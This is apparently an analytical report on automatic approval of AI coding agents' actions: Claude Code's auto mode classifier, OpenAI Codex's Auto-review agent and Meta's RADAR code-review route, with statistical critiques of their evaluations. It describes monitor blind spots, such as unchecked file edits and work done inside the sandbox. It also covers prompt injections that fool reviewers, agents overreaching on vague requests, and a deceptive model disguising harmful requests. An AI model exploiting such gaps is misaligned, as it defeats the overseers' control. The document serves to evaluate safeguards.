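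Ten runs of one scenario use the same hidden instructions and task, so a model that resists the first run will probably resist the other nine. The 720 failed attacks are therefore not independent trials, and the rule of three, which assumes independence, can't establish that the true success rate is below 3/720, or 0.42%. The repeats help measure how reliably a model resists these particular attacks, but they add much less information about attacks nobody has tried yet.

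Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. For n trials in groups of m, with correlation ρ between trials in the same group, it is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here n = 720 and m = 10. If the runs of a scenario were unrelated (ρ = 0), the effective sample would be 720. At ρ = 0.5 it would be about 131, which gives an upper bound of 2.3%. If all ten runs always ended the same way (ρ = 1), the effective sample would be 72 and the bound 4.2%. We can't tell from the data which value of ρ is right, because every run ended the same way. Even the 4.2% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of what real attackers will try, and an attacker who studies auto mode will probably try attacks they don't cover.

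### Why AmPermBench found far more misses

These tests used obvious dangers or deliberate attacks. Many problems in ordinary work start with a legitimate but vague request, such as "clean up old branches" in Anthropic's incident log. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on such requests in April 2026, a few weeks after its launch, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as the first independent evaluation of the system.

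The AmPermBench benchmark has 128 prompts based on four tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored build files. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but may leave open which targets they mean, how much the action may affect or how risky it may be. The researchers who built it came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and used Claude Opus to label each action, with human checks.

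The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier checked only 160 of the 253, because the other 93 were file edits inside the project, which skip it. Among the 160, it missed 70.3% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Only one set of whole-number counts fits all these percentages.

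| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the classifier, should be blocked | 27 | 64 | 91 |
| Seen by the classifier, harmless | 22 | 47 | 69 |
| File edits that should be blocked | 0 | 51 | 51 |
| Harmless file edits | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| All actions | 49 | 204 | 253 |

On this workload, the classifier blocked 30% of the actions it should have blocked and 32% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than blocking three actions in ten at random. This is more serious than the 70.3% miss rate alone, because a reviewer that misses many of the actions it should block can still be useful if it rarely blocks harmless ones.

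Ji and colleagues nevertheless attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload. A miss rate is an average over the cases in the test, so the same classifier can produce both results. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of clear cases and 80% of vague ones. If one case in ten is vague, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. If all of them are vague, it is 80%.

This explanation reconciles the numbers but doesn't solve the practical problem. AmPermBench matters more for choosing a default if real users often make vague requests that an agent could take too far, and nobody has published a good estimate of how often they do. The misread consent in Anthropic's March evaluation suggests that such cases occur.

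The benchmark may exaggerate the problem with file edits. When the command-line tool they expected wasn't available, agents often edited a file that recorded the system's state. The miss rate reached 92.9% on the build-file cleanup task. In a normal workplace, the tool would usually be available, and the agent would use a shell command that the classifier could check. Version control lets users undo a bad edit to source code, but it helps less with a configuration file that another program acts on immediately.

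Anthropic has changed several parts of auto mode since April. According to its documentation, Anthropic now uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier and blocks the deletion of stored resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It also blocks commands on a shared cluster that would affect anything beyond the resource the user named, such as other people's jobs. These rules address the kinds of mistake that AmPermBench provoked, so auto mode might well do better if the benchmark were run again.

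Most file edits still go unchecked, although the classifier does check edits to certain protected paths. Even if the classifier had blocked all 91 bad actions it checked in AmPermBench, auto mode would still have missed the 51 bad edits, a miss rate of 36%. Some harmful edits are now checked later, when the agent commits or pushes them, but that is too late if the edit has already taken effect.

No one appears to have published a rerun of AmPermBench on a later version. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) compares auto mode with other systems, using Claude Code 2.1.288. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was another non-Claude model, so the results can't show how Anthropic's own classifier has changed.

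AmPermBench also had no human approvers. Users know which branches they meant, so their review should help most with vague requests, provided they read the approval prompt. The testers' record with obvious dangers gives little reason to expect that users would read it. The most useful next test would be a version of the tester study in which people review actions taken on vague requests in their own projects, because it would compare human and automatic review where the person has the greatest advantage.

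### Enterprise customers and the other Claude apps

In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for them within about a month. According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode became the default for cloud providers on 25 September 2026 and for every plan on 28 September. Both changes apply to terminal and VS Code sessions where the user or administrator hasn't chosen another mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

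Administrators can also turn auto mode off or choose another default. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), the first question an organisation should settle is which permission mode each group of users starts in and who may change it.

Anthropic has already reversed one part of the rollout. On 29 September, it made auto mode the default for some runs without a user present, mainly those that go through cloud providers. Since version 2.1.302, these runs start in manual mode again. Because no user is there to approve actions, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or program to approve it.

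The company can also switch auto mode off temporarily from its servers, and affected sessions then start in manual mode. In its August announcement, it did not give a miss rate or level of harm that would lead it to do so.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data in the announcement are specifically for Claude Code.

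Those data may not apply well to assistants in other apps. Much of a coding agent's work happens in files under version control, where people can undo mistakes, while an assistant in another app may send messages or change calendars. Trajectory Labs' browser tasks are the closest to this kind of work, but they measured resistance to attacks, not whether an agent goes beyond an honest request.

Some of Anthropic's customers already treat messages differently from code. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

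Anthropic made a similar choice in Claude Duet, an assistant it introduced the same week as the October announcement. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Duet needs the user's approval for sensitive actions. According to Inc. Russia, these include sending messages, making payments, signing documents and deleting things, and Duet needs approval for them even though it also uses the classifier that protects Claude Code. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves.

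## How OpenAI's Codex has a second agent answer approval requests

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks most shell commands before they run. OpenAI's Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions the sandbox forbids. In late April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent answers approval requests in the user's place.

### The sandbox, the approval policy and the reviewer

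Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do, when it must ask for approval and who answers. The sandbox determines what the agent can do. In the usual mode for local work, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine commands, but it has no network access. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox*, the same limits apply to any program that Codex starts, such as git or a test runner.

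The approval policy sets when the agent must ask for approval. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex asks whenever it needs to go beyond the sandbox. A stricter policy also makes it ask before running any command outside a trusted set. Under the "never" policy, it doesn't ask at all.

Auto-review changes only the last setting, which decides who answers approval requests. It doesn't give Codex network access or let it write to more folders. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on moves nearly every kind of request from the user to the second agent at once, including requests for blocked network connections, edits outside the project folder and visits to new websites. One exception is permission to operate another application on the user's screen, which Codex still requests from the user.

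### One request on its way through Auto-review

Suppose a user asks Codex to "clean up old branches", as in the incident from Anthropic's log. Codex lists the branches and tries to delete some on the shared server. The sandbox blocks network access, so Codex has to request approval. Deleting branches on the user's own machine would probably need approval too, because git records them in a folder that the sandbox makes read-only.

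The reviewer receives the proposed command and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

The reviewer therefore receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, which doesn't get the agent's prose or tool results. It can check that the branches in the command came from a real list. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and any excuses the agent offers. Anthropic found that adding this material made its classifier worse. OpenAI hasn't reported a similar comparison for Auto-review.

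The reviewer then assesses how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorised it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the criteria:

| Risk level | Decision |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | May run if the policy allows it |
| High | Needs sufficient authorisation from the user and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | Denied |

Deleting shared branches is probably high-risk, and the user's instruction to "clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server, so the reviewer should deny the request. If the user had named the branches and the server, the reviewer could approve the same command. An early version of the reviewer, described in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, approved requests automatically only if their risk score was below 80. Rating the danger and the user's consent separately makes it easier to see which one the reviewer misjudged.

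If the review hits an error or times out, the command doesn't run. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the delay isn't evidence that the command is dangerous.

When the reviewer denies a request, it gives its reasons. Codex also tells the agent not to seek the same result another way, and to continue only if it finds a materially safer alternative. Otherwise the agent must stop and ask the user. In this case, it could show the user the list of branches and ask which ones to delete.

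Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. An approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit is needed to stop an agent that mixes bad requests with harmless ones. In OpenAI's internal use, about 1% of requests are denied, so 10 denials in 50 reviews would be a strong sign that something unusual is happening.

The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

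### What happened to 10,000 actions

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved the request | 713 |
| Auto-review denied it and Codex found a safer route | 4 |
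| Auto-review denied it and Codex asked the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The effective approval rate is the share of all actions that went ahead as proposed, which is (9,280 + 713) ÷ 10,000, or 99.93%. It is a poor measure of the reviewer because most actions ran in the sandbox without review. If Auto-review had denied all 720 requests, the rate would still have been 92.8%.

All 720 requests would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but only 3 did with Auto-review, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI rounds this to roughly 200-fold, which is sensible because one more interruption would have made it 180-fold. Auto-review's approvals account for most of the reduction, bringing the interruptions down from 720 to 7. Codex brought them down to 3 by finding safer routes after a denial.

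The ratio also depends on how many requests would otherwise have reached the user. Suppose OpenAI changed the sandbox settings so that 360 of the approved requests no longer needed review. Auto-review would still deny 7 requests and the user would still be interrupted 3 times, but the reduction would be only 120-fold. OpenAI recommends such changes when too many mundane actions need review, provided the new permissions are narrow.

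OpenAI's own settings are unusually well developed, so another company could get quite different numbers from the same reviewer. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes lists of allowed and forbidden websites, and rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. Administrators also require staff to keep the sandbox on.

### Why past approvals are a poor standard

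To measure usability, Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved in OpenAI's internal Codex sessions in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them.

Auto-review stopped only about 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks legitimate work, even if every denial was a mistake. But the figure is weak evidence that its decisions were right, because users may have approved some requests that they should have refused. OpenAI warns that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of limited expertise, fatigue or both.

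Suppose users approved 1,000 requests, of which 5 were in fact harmful. Four imaginary reviewers could then score as follows:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 5 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 99.5% |
| Catches most harm | 4 of 5 | 5 of 995 | 99.1% |
| Catches no harm | 0 of 5 | 9 of 995 | 99.1% |

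The reviewer that approves everything gets the best score, ahead of the one that makes no mistakes. The last two get the same score, though one of them is useless. A team that tuned its reviewer to agree with past approvals as often as possible would be training it to repeat the users' mistakes.

The sample also leaves out requests that users refused. A refusal is often more informative than an approval, because someone who approves requests without reading them will rarely refuse one. If Codex users refuse 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, about 30 requests are missing for every 970 in the sample. The published results don't include how many of those Auto-review would have approved, which matters a great deal for safety.

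Engineers could set a better standard by judging requests carefully without knowing what the user or Auto-review decided. They could check every request on which the two disagreed, which is only about 9 in 1,000, and a random sample of those that both approved. If they found nothing harmful in a sample of 3,000, the rule of three would put the harmful share of jointly approved requests below about 0.1%. Checking that sample would take about 32 hours at 38.6 seconds per request, the median time for reviewers with a full log in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

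Even these engineers couldn't fully replace the user's judgement, because they can tell that a deletion is dangerous but may not know whether the user wanted it. When it's unclear whether the user consented, OpenAI would have to ask them afterwards, preferably explaining the consequences.

### What the safety tests measured

OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Measuring a catch rate of about 90% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 380 harmful cases. Even if all 7 denied requests in the snapshot were harmful, OpenAI would need about 540,000 actions to collect that many. It would also have to find the harmful actions that Auto-review had approved, which matter most for the miss rate.

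The results give recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer stops, which is one minus the miss rate.

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three categories of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The overeagerness test covers unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. OpenAI's 90.3% on this test and the 83% that Anthropic reported for its classifier in March can't show which reviewer is better, because miss rates depend heavily on the test cases. OpenAI used synthetic incidents, while Anthropic used real ones.

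The headline recall for prompt injection, 99.3%, covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. A footnote gives 90.2% for all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. Recall on the additional categories would be about 81% if they made up half of the cases, or about 63% if they made up a quarter.

OpenAI says that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. They may well be right, in which case some of the cases should not have been labeled harmful and the 90.2% figure is too low. The test would then need better labels, ideally from people who haven't seen Auto-review's verdicts, because a researcher who reads a plausible reason for allowing an action may accept it too quickly.

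MonitoringBench scores whole records of an agent's work, and Auto-review gets credit for a record if it would reject at least one action in it. This is easier than catching each harmful action. If each record contained three harmful steps and the reviewer's errors were independent, a reviewer that caught only 66% of them would still score 96%. Auto-review would also get credit for a rejection that came after the damage was done.

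OpenAI doesn't report how many cases any of these tests contained, so it's impossible to calculate the margins of error.

In the outside test by Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded less often against Codex with Auto-review than with Full Access. Full Access removes the sandbox as well as the approvals, so the reviewer may account for only part of the difference.

### Why OpenAI accepts an imperfect reviewer

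OpenAI mainly argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. Users who get too many prompts switch to Full Access or write rules that allow almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users allowed every command starting with "python". Manual approval also makes long background tasks impractical, because the agent may stop every few minutes to wait for approval.

The company also sees a benefit in having a separate agent decide. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it has a reason to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, which also makes its decisions easier to test.

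These are good reasons to prefer Auto-review to Full Access, but weaker reasons to prefer it to a person who reads requests carefully, because OpenAI didn't measure how many harmful requests its users catch. By April, most of the Codex desktop app's token usage inside OpenAI came from Auto-review mode, and the company says this increased its confidence in a wider release. But people may choose the mode simply because it interrupts them less.

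After release, OpenAI continued to track approval and rejection rates, delays, user overrides and the commands that most often need review. A rise in overrides could show that the reviewer is wrongly blocking too many actions. But an increase in harmful actions that the reviewer approves could go unnoticed, because they look like any other approval. OpenAI relies on people and AI systems that try to fool the reviewer to find these mistakes. Its security team also uses Codex logs, including approval decisions, to investigate alerts from other security software.

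Some of those attempts to fool Auto-review have succeeded. OpenAI was working on fixes in April, but it doesn't expect this kind of reviewer to ever provide guarantees. It also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor.

The sandbox also doesn't stop every ordinary mistake or attack. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that commands can read many files outside the project, possibly including passwords and keys. Blocking the network prevents commands from uploading these files directly, but only until someone approves a connection. Commands can also change project files that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

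OpenAI's April post doesn't give a miss rate at which the company would return these requests to people. Codex stops a turn when repeated denials reach a limit, and administrators can prevent their staff from using Auto-review.

### Changes since April 2026

In April, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to use little reasoning. OpenAI said that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and user intent, so a newer reviewer might do better than the published results. But by July, the agent under review could be the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The April results may not hold for this agent, because a more capable agent may propose actions that are harder to judge.

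As of May, requests still went to the user by default. Version 0.147.0 has since added a command-line option that turns on Auto-review and keeps the sandbox in place, according to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex.

In October, OpenAI stopped counting reviews against the usage limits of people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, according to *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Reviews had used between 2% and 10% of a plan's allowance, which gave users a reason to choose Full Access instead.

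OpenAI now also uses Auto-review as one of several protections for persistent agents, according to *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*. The April tests may poorly predict how well it works for these agents, because the reviewer judges authorisation partly from the user's messages, and an agent that works for days may propose actions long after the user's last message.

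## How Meta lets low-risk code changes skip human review

Auto mode and Auto-review judge single actions while an agent is working. Meta has automated a later step, the review that a finished code change normally needs before it joins the company's shared codebase. Meta engineers call such a change a "diff" and say it "lands" when it joins the codebase. RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Meta described in May 2026, lets some diffs land without human review. For many AI-generated diffs, the decision depends partly on how earlier diffs from the same source turned out.

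### Why Meta ran short of reviewers

Over one year, diffs (code changes) per developer at Meta rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The diffs that people landed also had 105.9% more significant lines of code each. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code (1.51 × 2.059) for colleagues to review. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

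Meta's existing Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a diff is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), some teams used to freeze large parts of the codebase during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping week. With the score, they could let the safer diffs through. During one partner event in 2024, they landed more than 10,000 diffs that a freeze would have blocked, with what the company calls minimal production impact. RADAR uses the same score to help decide whether a person has to review a diff.

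### From runbook to landed diff

Suppose an engineer writes a runbook, a reusable instruction for one kind of code change. It tells an AI agent to find features that have been switched off for six months and delete their code. RACER, Meta's system for running runbooks, produces a diff that removes an old banner from a checkout page and deletes the banner's tests.

RADAR first identifies the source of the diff, because the rules depend on it. For a runbook, it checks the recent record, the daily limit and a denylist. It then applies fixed rules to the diff itself, which exclude any diff that is open source, needs an additional review, or touches code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate financial reporting. For example, a change to code that records revenue might be excluded, while a change to a banner on a checkout page would probably pass.

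The Diff Risk Score comes next. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, explains how the model behind it works. Meta further trained a language model for code on its own diffs, so that the model learned how a diff's title, summary and test plan relate to the edits. It then trained the model on past diffs labelled 1 for risky or 0 for safe. For a new diff, the model predicts the label, and Meta calculates a risk score from the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "0".

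RADAR compares this score with a percentile threshold. A threshold at the 20th percentile admits the safest 20% of diffs. Only the ranking matters, so the model can overstate every diff's risk without changing which ones qualify, as long as their order stays the same. The drawback is that a percentile sets the share of diffs that qualify without limiting how risky they are. If AI agents made all diffs riskier and Meta recalculated the percentiles, RADAR would still admit the safest 20%, even though those diffs would be riskier than before.

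For the score to be useful, blocking the diffs it ranks as riskiest has to stop far more severe incidents than blocking the same number at random. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment*, the 2025 paper that introduced the score, notes that blocking a random 10% of diffs would stop 10% of severe incidents on average, if diffs cause all of them.

If the banner diff scores low enough, a language model reads the code in a step Meta calls Automated Code Review. The model looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, better error handling or added tests, and for signs of risk, such as a change to business logic that needs human judgement. It may approve a change in how the software behaves, but only if it finds the change correct and low-risk. If it finds any sign of risk, the diff goes to a person.

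The reviewing model must also give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 for every edit in the diff. If it gives a high score to deleting the banner but a 6 to deleting a shared helper function, a person reviews the whole diff. This score is separate from the confidence of the agent that wrote the code. A score of 8 doesn't mean the model is right 80% of the time, unless Meta has checked the scores against outcomes.

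Deterministic validation uses fixed rules to check, for example, whether the builds and tests have reached an acceptable state. A diff that passes every check lands after a set delay, during which a human reviewer can still reject it.

A failure at any stage sends the diff to human review. A mistaken rejection does little harm, because the diff only gets the review it would have needed without RADAR. Meta can therefore use a much stricter reviewer than those of Anthropic or OpenAI, whose false blocks interrupt an agent mid-task.

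### How a runbook earns automatic landing

Meta decides runbook by runbook which ones may use this route:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Production incidents | None in the past 60 days |
| Reverts (diffs undone after landing) | Low rate |
| Rejections by reviewers | Low rate |
| Experience | A minimum number of landed diffs |
| Daily cap | Between 10 and 2,000 diffs, depending on the runbook |
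| Risk score | Safest 20% of diffs, or safest 50% for runbooks with strong records |

The minimum number of landed diffs matters because 60 days without an incident is stronger evidence of safety when a runbook lands more diffs. At 10 diffs a day, a runbook lands 600 in that time, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on its incident rate. At 2,000 a day, it lands 120,000, and the bound falls to 1 in 40,000. Both bounds are optimistic because the rule assumes that diffs are independent, and diffs from one runbook resemble each other.

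Before promotion, people review the runbook's diffs, so a record without incidents doesn't show how many bad diffs the reviewers stopped. The limit on rejections counts those diffs, provided the reviewers read what they approve. After promotion, fewer people look at the diffs before they land, so a low rejection rate is weaker evidence that the diffs are safe, and Meta has to rely more on reverts and incidents.

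Daily caps limit the damage a runbook can do before anyone notices. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, a runbook capped at 10 diffs a day can land at most 30 faulty ones, compared with 6,000 for a runbook capped at 2,000 a day.

Meta gives runbooks with established safety records a second promotion by putting them on an allowlist, which moves them from the 20th to the 50th percentile and lets them land a wider range of diffs. Other runbooks and AI tools stay at the 20th percentile. These thresholds apply in one unnamed organisation within Meta and in that organisation's partners. Other organisations set their own thresholds and choose which automated sources to permit. Meta also says the same unnamed organisation has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score effectively no longer stops anything. That is hard to reconcile with the two percentiles, unless the organisation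 treats some bots differently.

The denylist blocks a runbook from automatic landing, regardless of its record. Engineers can use a list like this when they know about a problem that hasn't yet caused a revert or an incident.

A runbook that causes a production incident also goes back to human review, because its record must be free of incidents for 60 days. Other runbooks are unaffected. The rule acts quickly and leaves little room for argument, but if nobody corrects the instruction that caused the incident, the runbook could qualify again after 60 days with the same fault.

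### Different rules for scripts and people

Some automated changes come from deterministic codemods, scripts that make the same mechanical edit wherever it applies, such as renaming a function in 5,000 files. These scripts don't use a language model. Meta approves each script once, and its diffs then skip both the risk score and the AI review.

This makes sense because the script's rule determines every edit, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading the 5,000th renamed function. It also makes the one approval more important, since a mistake in the rule could appear in all 5,000 files. An AI agent that follows a runbook may handle each file differently, so approving the runbook can't replace checking the agent's diffs.

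| Source | What Meta checks about the source | What RADAR checks in each diff |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | The script, once | No risk score or AI review |
| AI codemod | Its configuration | Risk score and AI review |
| Runbook | Its 60-day record and daily volume | Risk score and AI review |
| Person | Job role or recent experience, and an on-call rotation | Risk score and AI review |

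Edits by AI codemods can vary as much as a runbook's, but AI codemods need neither a 60-day record nor a daily cap. Meta vets their configuration instead, but that check may not show how the model behaves on unusual code.

Diffs written by people go through two steps. In the first, RADAR checks the author, the files and the build results, then applies the risk score and the AI review. By default, only the safest 5% of diffs qualify. Engineers, data scientists and anyone who has committed more than 10 diffs in the past year can use this route, but software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for 60 days first. A diff that passes can land immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards.

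RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether the change needs even the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer. The default threshold is lower for human authors than for runbooks, perhaps because a person can write any kind of change, while a runbook makes only one kind.

### Why a low incident rate doesn't prove a good reviewer

Meta reports that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. On its busiest day, it reviewed about 25,000. The diffs it landed were reverted at one third the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

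It would be easy to conclude that RADAR is a better reviewer than Meta's engineers. But RADAR picks out diffs that it predicts will be safe and leaves the rest to people. Suppose each group contains 100,000 diffs:

| | Diffs that RADAR lands | Diffs that people review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty before the final review | 10 | 1,000 |
| Faults that the final review catches | 0 | 500 |
| Incidents | 10 | 500 |

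RADAR's incident rate is one fiftieth of the human rate in this example, although its final review caught nothing and the human reviewers caught half of all faults. The difference comes entirely from how the diffs were sorted into the two groups, which is selection bias. Meta's statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they can't separate the effect of review from the effect of selection.

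Real selection is probably weaker than in the table, but there are signs that it is strong. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, only half of all diffs score low enough to qualify, yet RADAR recently approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Either the eligible diffs were already safer than average before RADAR scored them, or many of them skipped the threshold. Meta also describes the diffs that RADAR reviews as qualitatively different from those that people typically review, though it says this while discussing how code review also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers.

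The ratios may also overstate RADAR's safety, because Meta calculates both rates by dividing by all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that RADAR didn't land. If the reverts and incidents all came from diffs that RADAR landed, the rates per landed diff would be 1.61 times as high (535,290 ÷ 331,720). The incident rate would then be about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs, and the revert rate would be a little over half. If Meta also counted reverts and incidents from diffs that RADAR passed to people, the ratios would mix the results of automatic and human review.

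Reverts and incidents also miss some faults, because engineers may fix a mistake with a new diff instead of reverting the old one. They sometimes revert a harmless diff as a precaution. When several diffs land at about the same time, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident.

Meta reports that domain experts examined all the incidents. The wording is not entirely clear, but the experts seem to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This suggests that skipping human review did little harm in those cases. But Meta gives only a ratio, so the number of incidents is unknown. If there were 10, the result would still be compatible with human reviewers catching as many as about 26% of such faults. The experts were also guessing about reviews that never took place, though hindsight would normally make a fault look easier to catch.

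RADAR tries to choose diffs that are very unlikely to cause an incident, which strengthens the case for skipping their review. A human review is worthwhile only if its cost is less than the chance of an incident, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches the fault and by the loss the incident would cause. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary diffs causes an incident and an incident costs $100,000. At one fiftieth of that rate, a RADAR diff would have an expected loss of $2, which pays for 72 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Skipping a longer review would make sense even if engineers caught every fault. At $1 million per incident, the same diff would justify up to 12 minutes of review. People outside Meta can't make this calculation with real figures unless the company publishes its incident rate and typical loss per incident.

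### A fair test on the same diffs

To learn whether RADAR's review is as good as a person's, Meta would have to compare them on the same kind of diff. It could randomly choose which RADAR-approved diffs also need a human review before landing. The reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR has approved the diffs, because they might then read less carefully. Because the choice is random, any difference in reverts or incidents between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the human review.

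Reverts are common enough to make this practical. If the revert rate were 1% without human review and 0.8% with it, Meta would need about 35,000 diffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR could land that many in under a week at its peak volume. Incidents are much rarer, so distinguishing 2 per 100,000 diffs from 1 would take over 2 million diffs in each group, about seven times as many as RADAR has landed so far.

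Meta has run this kind of trial on its riskiest diffs. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned an extra reviewer to some of more than 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5%, along with a warning that the author could bypass by giving a reason. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%, so Meta can randomise review without much disruption. But a lower risk score only predicts fewer incidents, so a trial of RADAR should measure faults directly.

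Generated tests could help find those faults. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that a language model writes for a single diff. The tests are designed to fail, and a failure exposes a change in how the software behaves. Fixed rules and several language models filter out probable false alarms, and people still review some of the results. Running such tests on both groups could reveal bugs that never become incidents. Because the tests run the code, they may also find faults that a reviewer would miss by reading it.

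The web hosting company Vercel took a more gradual approach, described in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A PR, or pull request, is much the same as a diff. Vercel first classified PRs by risk without changing how anyone worked, in effect a shadow run, and spent about three weeks improving the prompt until the results agreed well enough with its own assessment. It then showed engineers the labels and let them report mistakes. Low-risk PRs began to skip human review only after that.

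Vercel reverted none of the 671 PRs that skipped human review. It puts the upper bound on the revert rate at 0.6% and concludes that skipping review didn't increase reverts, but the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable increase. If 0.2% of reviewed low-risk PRs were reverted and skipping review doubled that rate, there would still be about a 7% chance of no reverts in 671 PRs.

### What relaxing the risk threshold changed

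Meta also moved a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which doubled the share of diffs with a low enough score to qualify. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, and 26.31% of diffs passed the first step of the route for human authors. Meta says the change increased approvals but gives no earlier rates, so readers can't tell how large the increase was.

The safety evidence is even weaker. Meta says reverts and incidents remained stable, citing the same ratios across all 535,000 diffs, one third for reverts and one fiftieth for incidents. These ratios combine diffs from before and after the change, so they could hide an increase. Suppose three quarters of the diffs came before the change, when their incident rate was one seventy-fifth of the rate for other diffs. If that ratio then tripled to one twenty-fifth, the combined figure would still be one fiftieth.

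Meta should report reverts and incidents separately for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles, since the relaxation affected only those. Separate figures for the two periods would help, but they would still include many diffs below the 25th percentile, which qualified all along. Meta also warns that other parts of the system, including the models and the list of approved sources, may have changed around the time of the relaxation.

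Meta could have relaxed the threshold for a random half of the diffs in that range and kept human review for the rest. It could then have compared the two groups' revert rates to measure how many reverts the extra approvals caused, separately from the effects of the other changes. A smaller step, to the 30th percentile for example, would have put fewer diffs at risk during the test.

### How much faster the diffs close

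Meta says RADAR reduces the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that diffs reviewed by people took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%.

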